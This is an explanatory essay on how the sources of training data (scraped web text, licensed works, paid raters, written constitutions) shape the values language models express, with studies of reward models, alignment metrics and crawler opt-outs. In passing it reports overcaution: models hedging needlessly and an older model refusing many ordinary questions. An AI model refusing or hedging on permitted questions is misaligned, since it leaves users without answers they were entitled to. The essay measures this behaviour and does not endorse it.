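# How the sourcing of AI training data decides whose values models learn

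## How people's values reach a model through its training data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a large body of examples, called the training data. Most of those examples come from people who wrote web pages and books, typed questions into chatbots, or were paid to judge a model's answers. Only some of them knew that a developer would use what they produced. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: the public internet, material from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. A contributor is anyone, paid or unpaid, whose writing, ratings or conversations are used in training.

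Much of what contributors supply is grammar and fact, but some of it is opinion. A model acquires values from those opinions, meaning the positions it takes on questions that facts alone do not settle. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definition in *Value Drifts*. They contrast "What is the current immigration rate?", which has a factual answer, with "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which calls for a judgment. To measure a model's value on a topic, they asked it 50 questions of the second kind, collected five responses to each, and had a second model estimate how likely each response was to support, oppose or stay neutral. The average of these estimates is the model's value on that topic. This definition describes the model's output, so it leaves open whether the model believes anything. It will also miss values that show only in tone.

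### One opinion, four ways in

A schoolteacher might write on her blog that her country should admit more immigrants, and a developer's crawler might copy the page. The page then goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns only to predict text. Her post makes the model very slightly more likely to produce sentences like hers, and each post by someone who disagrees with her does the same for the opposing view. Pretraining produces a base model, which at this stage tends to continue documents rather than answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, a gambling act and a convention on plant varieties.

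A base model therefore has no settled position on immigration, only likelihoods, but those likelihoods favor some values over others. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, prompted two small pretrained models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, with questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama gave relatively higher probability to words about individual achievement and independence, and Gemma to words about love and relationships. The two models differ in more than their training text, so the comparison cannot attribute the difference to any particular group of writers. It does show that the models have something like values before any rater starts work.

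After pretraining, people can also pass their values to a model by writing example answers under contract. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable, word by word. The model therefore learns from any position an answer takes, as well as from its spelling and layout. This stage can use few writers and relatively few examples, which gives each writer a much larger share of the data than a blogger has in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports hiring about 40 contractors and fine-tuning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 prompts, or roughly 300 per contractor if they split the work evenly.

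Training data can change the opinions a model expresses even when nobody intends it to. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama base model on two popular collections of example answers, neither built to teach opinions. Fine-tuning on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated tasks and answers, barely changed the share of neutral responses but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. Earlier models wrote the answers in both collections, so any human views in them reached Llama indirectly.

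Third, a person can influence a model's values by working as a rater, someone a developer asks to write, score or compare model answers. When comparing answers, she reads a question and two candidates, and picks one. Many such picks make up preference data. She can only favour an answer she is shown, so if both candidates avoid the subject of immigration, her choice can't convey her view of it. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Some early interfaces let raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers then reduced these ratings to which answer won.

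### From picks to a trained assistant

The developer next trains a reward model, a second model that reads an answer and outputs a score. Its training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

**P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))**

This is the logistic function of the gap. For a gap of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater picks A 73 percent of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these percentages, because the gaps stay the same.

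In training, the picks are known and the scores are not, so the developer adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the observed picks as probable as possible. An unexpected pick causes a larger correction than an expected one. If A's score leads by 1, the correction is about 2.7 times as large when the rater picks B as when she picks A. If a hundred raters compare the same pair and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap is again about 1. The formula gives the same gap whether all hundred raters waver or 73 are sure of A and 27 are sure of B, which causes much of the later trouble over conflicting judgments.

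The assistant then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a limit, this training could move the assistant far from the model that produced plausible language, which is the reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives for keeping a reference model. The developer therefore subtracts from each score a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers drift from those of the reference model, which is the assistant's starting point and usually the fine-tuned model.

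How much the penalty matters is easy to see in numbers. In the ideal solution that Lambert derives, each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that everything adds up to one, where β is the weight of the penalty. Say the fine-tuned model gives a pro-immigration answer 10 percent and a cautious one 90, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. With β at 1, the pro-immigration answer rises to about 23 percent. With β at a quarter, it rises to about 86. The raters' choices are identical in the two cases, and someone at the company sets β. (Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. It uses the same formula and has a β of its own.)

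A reward model's scores depend on its pretraining as well as its raters, because it is built from a language model. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When scoring answers for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The people who wrote the web pages used in pretraining still influenced the scores after the models were trained on the raters' preferences.

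A fourth way for the teacher to influence the model, without any contact with it, is to persuade whoever drafts the developer's written principles to add a sentence about fairness to newcomers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives a prompt, two candidate answers and a principle, and selects the answer that fits the principle better. These selections replace a rater's, and the rest of the training stays the same. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and reports that Claude uses it to generate example answers and rank possible responses.

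A developer can apply one sentence in such a document to as many AI comparisons as it wants. Lambert estimates that an AI comparison costs less than a cent and a human one costs a dollar or more. Few people write the document, though. The title page of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people, "several Claude models, and many other contributors". How an AI grader interprets "fairness to newcomers" also depends on its own training, so the bloggers and contractors who contributed to that training still influence how the principle is applied.

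Some of these four routes shape a model's values more than others. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning set most of a model's positions and that ordinary preference data seldom changed them afterwards.

### Contributors, instruction writers and choosers

In practice, the teacher's opinion passes through other people before it reaches the model, and the model can learn their values too.

Ouyang and colleagues were unusually frank about whose choices shaped InstructGPT. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and so decided which questions the model practised on. Contractors supplied the answers and rankings, following instructions written by the researchers, who also settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Those instructions may explain one of the model's flaws. InstructGPT hedged too much, sometimes telling users that a plain question had no single answer. The researchers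 suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. If they were right, a preference held by a few staff reached the assistant through the contractors' rankings and the reward model trained on them.

Values also come from the people who decide which sites to crawl, which applicants to hire and which records to throw out. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a test task, and they capped each customer at 200 prompts. OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering" of the data for a recent model, GPT-5.6.

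People who choose training data also decide how much of it reflects each group's values, and if they slightly favour one group, the model may favour that group more strongly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They trained models on sets of examples in which one group's share ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. When the models directly answered questions covered in training, they exaggerated the imbalance, so a group with 70 percent of the examples tended to get more than 70 percent of the model's agreement. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement stayed close to each group's share of the examples. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may not carry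 over to commercial systems.

### Four sourcing routes

Developers get human data by copying it, buying rights to it, paying for new work or accepting it for free. Which method they use largely determines whether the people who produced the data know they are contributing to a model.

| Route | Whom the developer asks | Whom the developer pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping public websites | Usually no one | No one | The site's owner, by blocking crawlers or closing off pages; an author only on her own site |
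| Licensing existing works | The rights holder, often a publisher or platform | The rights holder, who may or may not share with authors | The rights holder; an author only if she kept the rights or has a say by contract |
| Hiring people for new work | The rater or writer, often through a vendor | The vendor, the worker or both | The worker, by turning down the job |
| Accepting donations | The user or volunteer, sometimes only through a notice or a default setting | No one, though the service may be free | The user, by changing the setting or staying away |

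The site owner and the author are often different people, and the first two rows depend on that difference. In its European disclosure for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes crawlers that respect paywalls and password protection, and it points site owners to instructions for blocking them. This helps the teacher if she runs her own blog. If she posts on a platform such as Reddit, the platform decides whether to block crawlers, and it can also sell her posts. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and none of that money goes to the users. Of the 24 major deals the paper examined, only 7 paid the original creators. The publisher HarperCollins made a better deal for authors, licensing books at $5,000 a title and splitting the money evenly with the writer.

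Real arrangements also don't always fit neatly into one row. In the equivalent disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders. It ticked "Other" and described broad partnerships that may cover displaying a partner's content, access to its private archives, or both. InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who were told in a recurring notice that their data could train further models, so the prompts only loosely fit the last row as gifts.

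Model-generated text fits no row of the table, but it can also carry people's values. Liu and colleagues trained small student models on the outputs of teacher models that already leaned towards one group. The lean passed to the students even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. The people who shaped the teacher models therefore also influenced the students, though no one asked them about either.

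A data cooperative holds or licenses data for its members and answers to them. It is a form of ownership and can supply data through any of the four routes. For example, it might license its members' writing or pool conversations they choose to give.

### Whose values a model learns, and whose it should

Whether the choice of contributors changes a model's positions is a question of fact, and researchers can test it by varying the contributors, holding the rest of the training constant and measuring how the positions change. Measurement can't settle whose values the model should reflect, because that is a question about legitimacy and about what raters are for. Even if a developer names a target population, meaning the people whose values it says the model should reflect, and the model matches those values exactly, someone outside that population can still ask why it was the right one.

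*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) shows that an annotator's role matters even in routine decisions. Suppose she prefers a different response from the one the developer would have chosen. If her job is to extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time for, she has made an error and the developer may overrule her. If her job is to provide evidence, her disagreement is information about the facts or about what her community thinks. If she sits on a representative panel with authority over how the model behaves, the developer has a reason to act on the panel's decision even where it disagrees. The training data records her choice the same way in all three cases. Ouyang and colleagues described in detail whose preferences they had trained on, but added that they were not claiming these people were the right source.

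## Choosing which training data to spend on, and measuring the result

A developer who wants a model to reflect a particular group's values can spend money on a different base model, new example answers, more ratings, or better candidate answers for raters to judge. To compare these options, the developer needs to measure how far the model is from the group's values before and after spending.

### Putting a number on the gap

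The developer first names a target population, such as adults living in Brazil. It asks a sample of them a set of questions and records the share who pick each answer. It then asks the model the same questions many times and computes the distance between the two sets of shares.

Suppose the question is whether a country should admit more immigrants, the same number or fewer. The population splits 50/30/20 and the model splits 80/15/5. The simplest measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

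**½ × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30**

In other words, 30 percent of the model's answers would have to change for the two splits to match. A distance of 0 means the splits are identical, and a distance of 1 means the model gives only answers that nobody in the population chose.

Total variation ignores the order of the answers. A model that splits 80/0/20 also scores 0.30, although all its extra "more" answers come from the neighbouring option, "the same number". At 80/15/5, half of them come from "fewer", which is two steps away. Wasserstein distance counts those steps, giving 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.45 for the 80/15/5 model and 0.30 for the other. Dividing by two, the most steps an answer can move here, puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.225 and 0.15. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses this measure for questions with ordered answers and the Jensen–Shannon distance for questions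 without. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each split with the average of the two and comes to 0.28 for the 80/15/5 model. Subtracting the distance from 1 and averaging over all questions gives an alignment score.

A low distance can mislead, because a model that splits its answers evenly three ways, with no leaning, is only 0.17 from the population by total variation, closer than the model at 80/15/5. A model that always gives the most popular answer is 0.50 away. Whether that larger distance is a fault depends on what the developer wants, since a distance of zero requires a model that gives half its users one answer and the rest other answers. A developer who reports a distance should therefore also report what an evenly split model and a majority-only model would score on the same questions.

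Measuring a model against a whole population can also hide large differences between groups within it. If half the country splits 90/10/0 and the other half 10/50/40, the national split is still 50/30/20. A model that matches it exactly has a distance of zero from the country but 0.40 from each half. A developer who cares about the halves has to measure the distance from each one separately.

Small samples add to the measured distance. With five responses to a question, the model's shares can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, so the closest they can get to a 50/30/20 split is a distance of 0.10. If the developer computes a distance for each question and then averages them, asking more questions doesn't remove this error.

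### Asking the model in the way users do

Opinion surveys are a convenient source of questions because the human answers already exist. The developer gives the model each question with its options and records which one it picks. According to the earlier studies that Elle reviews, models often refuse, give an invalid answer, or change their choice when the wording or layout changes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) add in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that models often take different positions on a survey form than when writing freely. Users mostly ask models to write freely, so survey results may describe behaviour they rarely see.

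The human survey data in the comparison may also be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot. The World Values Survey, an international study, asks people how important God is in their lives and whether abortion is justifiable, and their answers differ clearly between countries. But when Zhang and colleagues gave people everyday chatbot requests and let them choose between responses that differed in the same values, preferences were similar across countries, and most of the disagreement was within each country. A developer relying on national survey averages would have predicted a difference between French and Indian users that their choices did not show.

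In open-ended tests, the model writes a full response, which is then classified. Bhatia and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots about things that mattered to them. They turned the prompts into plain questions, dropped the purely factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, from abortion to work. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the responses as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 labels and agreed with 92 percent. When a Google model relabelled 25,000 responses, 93 percent of its labels matched GPT-4o's.

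Those checks support the labels, but the three categories are coarse. Of 500 neutral items examined from one training set, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. A model that declines to talk about immigration would get the same score as one that lays out both sides, though few users would think them alike. Developers should therefore count refusals separately.

### Comparing reward models with the public

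A reward model only scores text, so it can't refuse to answer a survey question. Elle used this to measure opinion at the stage of training meant to encode people's preferences. The method gives a reward model a survey question with each possible answer in turn, then converts the scores into shares by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 become roughly 67, 24 and 9 percent. With only two answers, the conversion is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula.

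Elle applied this to seven openly available reward models, using PRISM and 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, whose respondents were sorted into 60 groups. How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. Against all PRISM respondents together, the best scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. The ranking of groups by how well they were matched varied much less between models. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes were among the worst matched.

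Elle interprets the stable order as a bias that the reward models share, which would affect any assistant trained on them. That may be right, but the evenly split model above suggests another possibility. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score will be closest to the groups whose members disagree most among themselves, whatever they believe. If several of the seven reward models have weak preferences on survey questions, they would rank the groups similarly without favouring anyone's opinions. Ranking the groups by their distance from a perfectly even split would help distinguish the two explanations.

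In the same work, Elle tested a cheap alternative to buying data: telling the reward model whose views to apply. Elle put a short description of a person before each question, or an instruction to answer as that person, or a question and answer establishing who they were. The effects were very small, and most reward models matched a group better without the description. The reward models' behaviour was less predictable on stereotypes than on opinions. On a test where "unknown" is sometimes the correct answer, one reward model never chose it, another tended to choose it, and all seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the scores are for reward models that developers have since replaced.

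### Example answers usually move positions most

A distance shows that a model is off target, but not which training data caused the error. To find out, researchers save copies of the model during training and test each one.

Bhatia and colleagues measured the effect of training data on small Llama and Qwen models. Their clearest result was that models took on the leaning of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on WildChat raised a Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by 0.01. The researchers traced this difference to the examples. On the topics they studied, 72 percent of WildChat conversations were neutral, largely because the older OpenAI model that wrote the replies refused so often, while 67 percent of Alpaca's examples were supportive.

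The models also became more neutral quickly. The WildChat model was close to its peak share of neutral responses after about 9 percent of training, or roughly 70,000 examples. The full Alpaca run went through about twice that many, so WildChat's larger size can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on two widely used sets of preference data. They tried three methods: proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual way to train an assistant against a reward model; direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model; and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO that also drops the reference model, so nothing explicitly keeps the model close to its starting point. They describe the resulting changes as minimal to none, which is fair for many topics and methods, but their figures include some sizeable exceptions. SimPO raised support for climate action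 by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 that Alpaca added. A developer can expect ordinary preference data to change a model's positions less than example answers do, but should still measure those positions afterwards.

The smaller effect usually comes from the answer pairs. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs, across both collections, took nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or style. For example, when a rater picks the clearer of two pro-immigration answers, the model learns to favor clarity rather than a position on immigration.

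To test this explanation, they had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supportive answer as preferred in one run and the opposing answer in another, and changed nothing else in the data. With DPO, the WildChat-trained Llama's support for abortion rose by 0.84 in the first run, and its opposition rose by 0.90 in the second. So preference data can reverse a model's position when the answers disagree and the labels consistently favour one side.

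The training method matters almost as much. From the same starting model and the same pairs, PPO moved the abortion figures by 0.01 at most, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. But on another of their fine-tuned models, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42. PPO's shift of 0.20 on climate came from ordinary pairs, while the contrasting pairs moved the WildChat-trained Llama's support by only 0.05, so a lack of disagreement between the answers can't be the whole explanation. All of these models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than commercial models, so the direction of the shifts may carry over better than the size of the shifts.

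### The base model's influence on the scores

Bhatia and colleagues began with finished base models, so their experiments can't show how much pretraining had already shaped the models' values. Christian and colleagues studied this using reward models, following up the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" with a larger test. They gave ten leading reward models, some built on Gemma and some on Llama, 54 versions of a question about the best or the worst thing in the world. The possible answers were words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words, which concern relationships, such as "friends" and "love".

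When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked words of communion higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. On average, both groups had more words of communion than of agency among their ten highest-scoring words. Gemma-based models averaged five words of communion and none of agency, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 of communion and 2.3 of agency.

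The ten models came from several developers who used different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, using the same preference data and settings and changing only the base model. The gap was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. Narrowing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human comparison, bringing two base models closer together on one pair of values would cost at least $100,000.

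Even that amount was not enough for a third base model, Qwen, whose reward model favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's and still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models still differed sharply after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a method designed to preserve part of the base model, which may also have preserved its leanings.

When two reward models move towards each other, both are moving towards the preferences in the preference data, and no one checked whether this brings them closer to the values of any human population. Most of the tests also use one-word answers, and the team trained only small models. But using larger models is unlikely to remove the problem. When the researchers compared the assistants themselves, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" mostly grew with model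 size.

A developer that starts from someone else's open model can easily switch between Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It could give each candidate base model the same brief fine-tuning, then run the intended distance test to see which one starts closest to the target population.

### Preferences that raters never get to express

Raters can only choose among the candidate answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the largest study of what this leaves out, combining a survey of 15,000 people, a test of 21 models and training experiments.

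The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) for a study of what people prefer in a chatbot's response to ordinary requests, such as help with a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother. It matched each sample to the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60, in a local language, and chose among four responses to each. Two of the responses were at opposite ends of a range of values, a third was balanced between them, and the fourth was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3.

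Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy and tolerance. For example, a traditional response to somebody who has suffered a loss might offer the comfort of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. When the two averages were charted, people in all five countries spread widely around the middle, with a substantial share in every corner.

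The 21 models expressed similar values. Zhang and colleagues had each one answer the same prompts freely 20 times, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was more or less traditional than the balanced one people had seen. In English, nearly every score fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. French, Italian and Portuguese responses leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The researchers call the similarity between models an algorithmic monoculture, and conclude that the models' English responses align with only 41 percent of human preferences.

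The 41 percent is the share of people who scored at least as high on each line as the lowest-scoring model on that line. It does not measure how many people liked the models' answers. The other 59 percent had preferences that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model's. The calculation also leaves out every occasion on which someone chose the default Llama response, which happened 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India.

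One reason to leave those choices out is that the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four responses. But the default would have received only 25 percent of choices by chance, so many people must have liked something about it, perhaps its style. With those choices restored, scores shift towards self-expression, while opinion stays balanced between traditional and secular. The survey therefore supports the claim that many people would pick a response expressing other values if they had one, and that models seldom produce it. It does not establish widespread dissatisfaction.

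Even that narrower claim, if true, is a problem for preference data. Developers usually generate candidate answers by running a model several times on one prompt, relying on the randomness in its word choice for variety. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, only 15 percent of sets contained a traditional response and only 30 percent contained one expressing survival values, averaged over the models. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values.

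They then tested what training can learn from such sets. Using about 5,500 prompts from PRISM, they prepared three collections of candidates. One came from a single Llama model in the ordinary way, another consisted of PRISM's original answers from 21 different models, and the last came from the same single Llama model with an instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." GPT-4o then played a rater who always wanted one kind of value, and the team trained Llama models on its choices. A second round of judging compared each retrained model with its original, so that 50 percent means training had changed nothing. These are the results of direct preference optimization on an 8-billion-parameter model:

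| Value the judge favoured | Ordinary candidates, one model | Ordinary candidates, 21 models | Deliberately different candidates, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |

Although the judge in this experiment applied a single preference with perfect consistency, the model learned almost nothing about traditional values from ordinary candidate responses. Drawing the candidates from 21 models helped only a little, because the models resemble one another. Adding one sentence of instruction, which didn't name any of the four values, helped far more. Asking a model for several answers at once works because the earlier answers are in its context when it writes the next one, so it can make that one different. This method, called negatively correlated sampling, raised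 the share of sets with a traditional response from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival response from 30 to 53 percent.

The remedy works less consistently than the researchers' summary implies. With other training methods, secular-rational values reached only 54 to 64 percent. In one combination, where the small model was given examples of survival-minded choices in its prompt instead of being retrained, the score fell from 49 percent with the 21-model candidates to 43 percent with the different ones.

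GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment shows how well training can pass on GPT-4o's idea of "traditional". This hardly affects the finding that similar candidates block learning, because the models failed to learn even when the same judge chose and graded. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it on two dimensions of value, and people may care about many others. The 21 models were also from the same generation as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and developers have since replaced most of them.

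### Why a new panel of raters may change little

Together, the experiments suggest that replacing only the raters will often achieve less than a developer hopes. Suppose an assistant trained on WildChat refuses most questions about immigration. Its developer recruits a balanced panel to compare pairs of the assistant's answers. Most pairs contain two refusals, and the panel picks the more polite one, as the previous raters would have. The retrained assistant refuses more politely, but its distance from the target population doesn't change.

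Suppose a developer pays a dollar for each set of candidates that a rater judges, and wants to learn how people feel about traditional responses. If 15 percent of sets include one, 10,000 judgments yield 1,500 that can help answer this question, at $6.67 each. If the developer raises that share to 60 percent by adding one sentence to a prompt, the same budget yields 6,000, at $1.67 each.

Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers quickly reset a model's positions, while Christian and colleagues found that the base model's leanings survive a great deal of training. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues tracked an assistant's position on topics that its example answers covered, while Christian and colleagues tracked how a reward model ranks single words that its preference data may barely cover. A plausible reading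 is that example answers determine a model's positions on the topics they cover, and the base model's leanings persist on topics that later data doesn't cover. No one has yet tested this by following the same values through every training stage of a single model.

Until someone does, a developer can start with the least expensive checks. They can measure the distance on several base models, classify the positions taken in their example answers, and generate a few hundred sets of candidates to count how many contain real disagreement. These checks require some computing and a person to check the judge's labels. If the example answers favor the wrong positions, replacing them is likely to help more than adding any number of ratings. If the candidates express the same positions, more ratings will mostly teach the model style.

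Even when candidates are deliberately different, the model that writes them determines what counts as diverse, and raters can't choose a view it leaves out. An unrepresentative panel can also do far more harm when choosing between sharply different answers than between similar ones. In the abortion experiment, reversing the labels on the same pairs moved one model in the opposite direction.

### Recruiting people to judge different answers

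Zhang and colleagues then collected such judgments from people and published them as the Community Alignment dataset. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A typical rater completed 26 conversations. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw the default response and three deliberately different ones, and in later turns they saw four different ones. The researchers told raters to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how far raters disagree about the same answers.

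The target population was people who use generative AI in each country, a narrower group than the adults in the YouGov survey. A data-labelling company hired the raters in two rounds during 2025 and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Raters had to complete ten training tasks, some of which included a trap in which one response was relevant and the other three were about something else. The team removed more than 350 people for failing this or other checks.

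The raters who remained did not match the target. In India 69 percent were men. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. The instructions and the written explanations that auditors had to read were all in English, which excluded anyone without some English even where the conversations were in Hindi or Portuguese. In the United States 42 percent of raters had at least some graduate education and only 8 percent had stopped at secondary school. Thirty-three percent described themselves as left-leaning and 17 percent as right-leaning.

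A second round of hiring targeted the missing groups, and the researchers then selected 2,215 raters who roughly matched their countries' populations on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education and did not try to balance politics. YouGov had matched education without apparent difficulty, but it was asking people to make 20 choices in a survey, while the labelling company needed people who would pass a training course, write in English and work through dozens of conversations.

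## Scraping the web: who wrote it, what filters keep and who opts out

Zhang and colleagues knew their raters' age, gender and schooling, so they could see which groups were missing. Developers who train base models on scraped data (text copied from public websites without an agreement with its authors) have no such records about the writers. But they can still work out whose writing gains or loses weight in the corpus, because they build it in steps. They crawl the web, obey or ignore sites that refuse crawling, filter out text they consider poor, and mix what remains.

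### What a crawl collects

Most developers start from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages that has been growing since 2008. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, report that filtered versions of it made up over 80 percent of the training text for GPT-3 and the first Llama. They sampled a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a recent crawl. The sample's languages and subjects resembled those of the most visited websites, but it had less pornography and more German.

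Little is known about where the people who write scraped web text live. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections drawn from Common Crawl. They used only clues in the web address, such as the national ending .pl, and could place 25.6 percent of the documents. These labels describe the address, not the writer. In the group of labels with the highest confidence, the label matched the server's country for 22 percent of the addresses they checked, and the region declared in the page's code for 41 percent.

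More is known about who writes on particular sites. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence on who writes the sources that developers like best. Wikipedia has a persistent gender imbalance among its editors, few of them live in rural areas, and a small number write most of the text. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were men and 59 percent were under 30. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In an open copy of that set, 1 percent of the 311,000 domains supplied 75 percent of the documents, with the BBC and *The Guardian* at the top.

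### Who refuses

Site owners refuse crawlers mainly through robots.txt, a file that names crawlers and lists the pages they should not fetch. The file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests from 2025 in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. The file also has legal weight in the European Union, where developers may mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved that use in a machine-readable form.

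Few sites opt out. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites from Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic, and popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern worldwide. Among the million most visited sites, 10.6 percent barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, compared with 25 percent of the top thousand. Only 4 percent of shopping sites barred it, compared with 34 percent of the news outlets they examined.

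Often a website's platform, rather than its owner, chooses to opt out. Lawenda compared the files with templates that platforms write for their customers. In the Czech Republic, one template from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, produced 78 percent of all opt-outs, and without it the national rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent. Opt-outs that a platform switches on by default reached 60 to 95 percent of its sites, while those that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1 percent. Lawenda did not ask the shopkeepers whether they knew about the setting, and it is legally unsettled whether a default counts as the rights holder's decision. One product decision at Shoptet can remove the text of thousands of Czech shops from the training data of a developer that obeys these files.

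Refusals also come too late for text that a crawler has already copied. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the crawl, but keeps what it collected earlier. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the sites behind a collection of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl, and found 353,000 robots.txt files with rules that named Common Crawl's crawler. The owners probably added these rules after Common Crawl had copied their pages.

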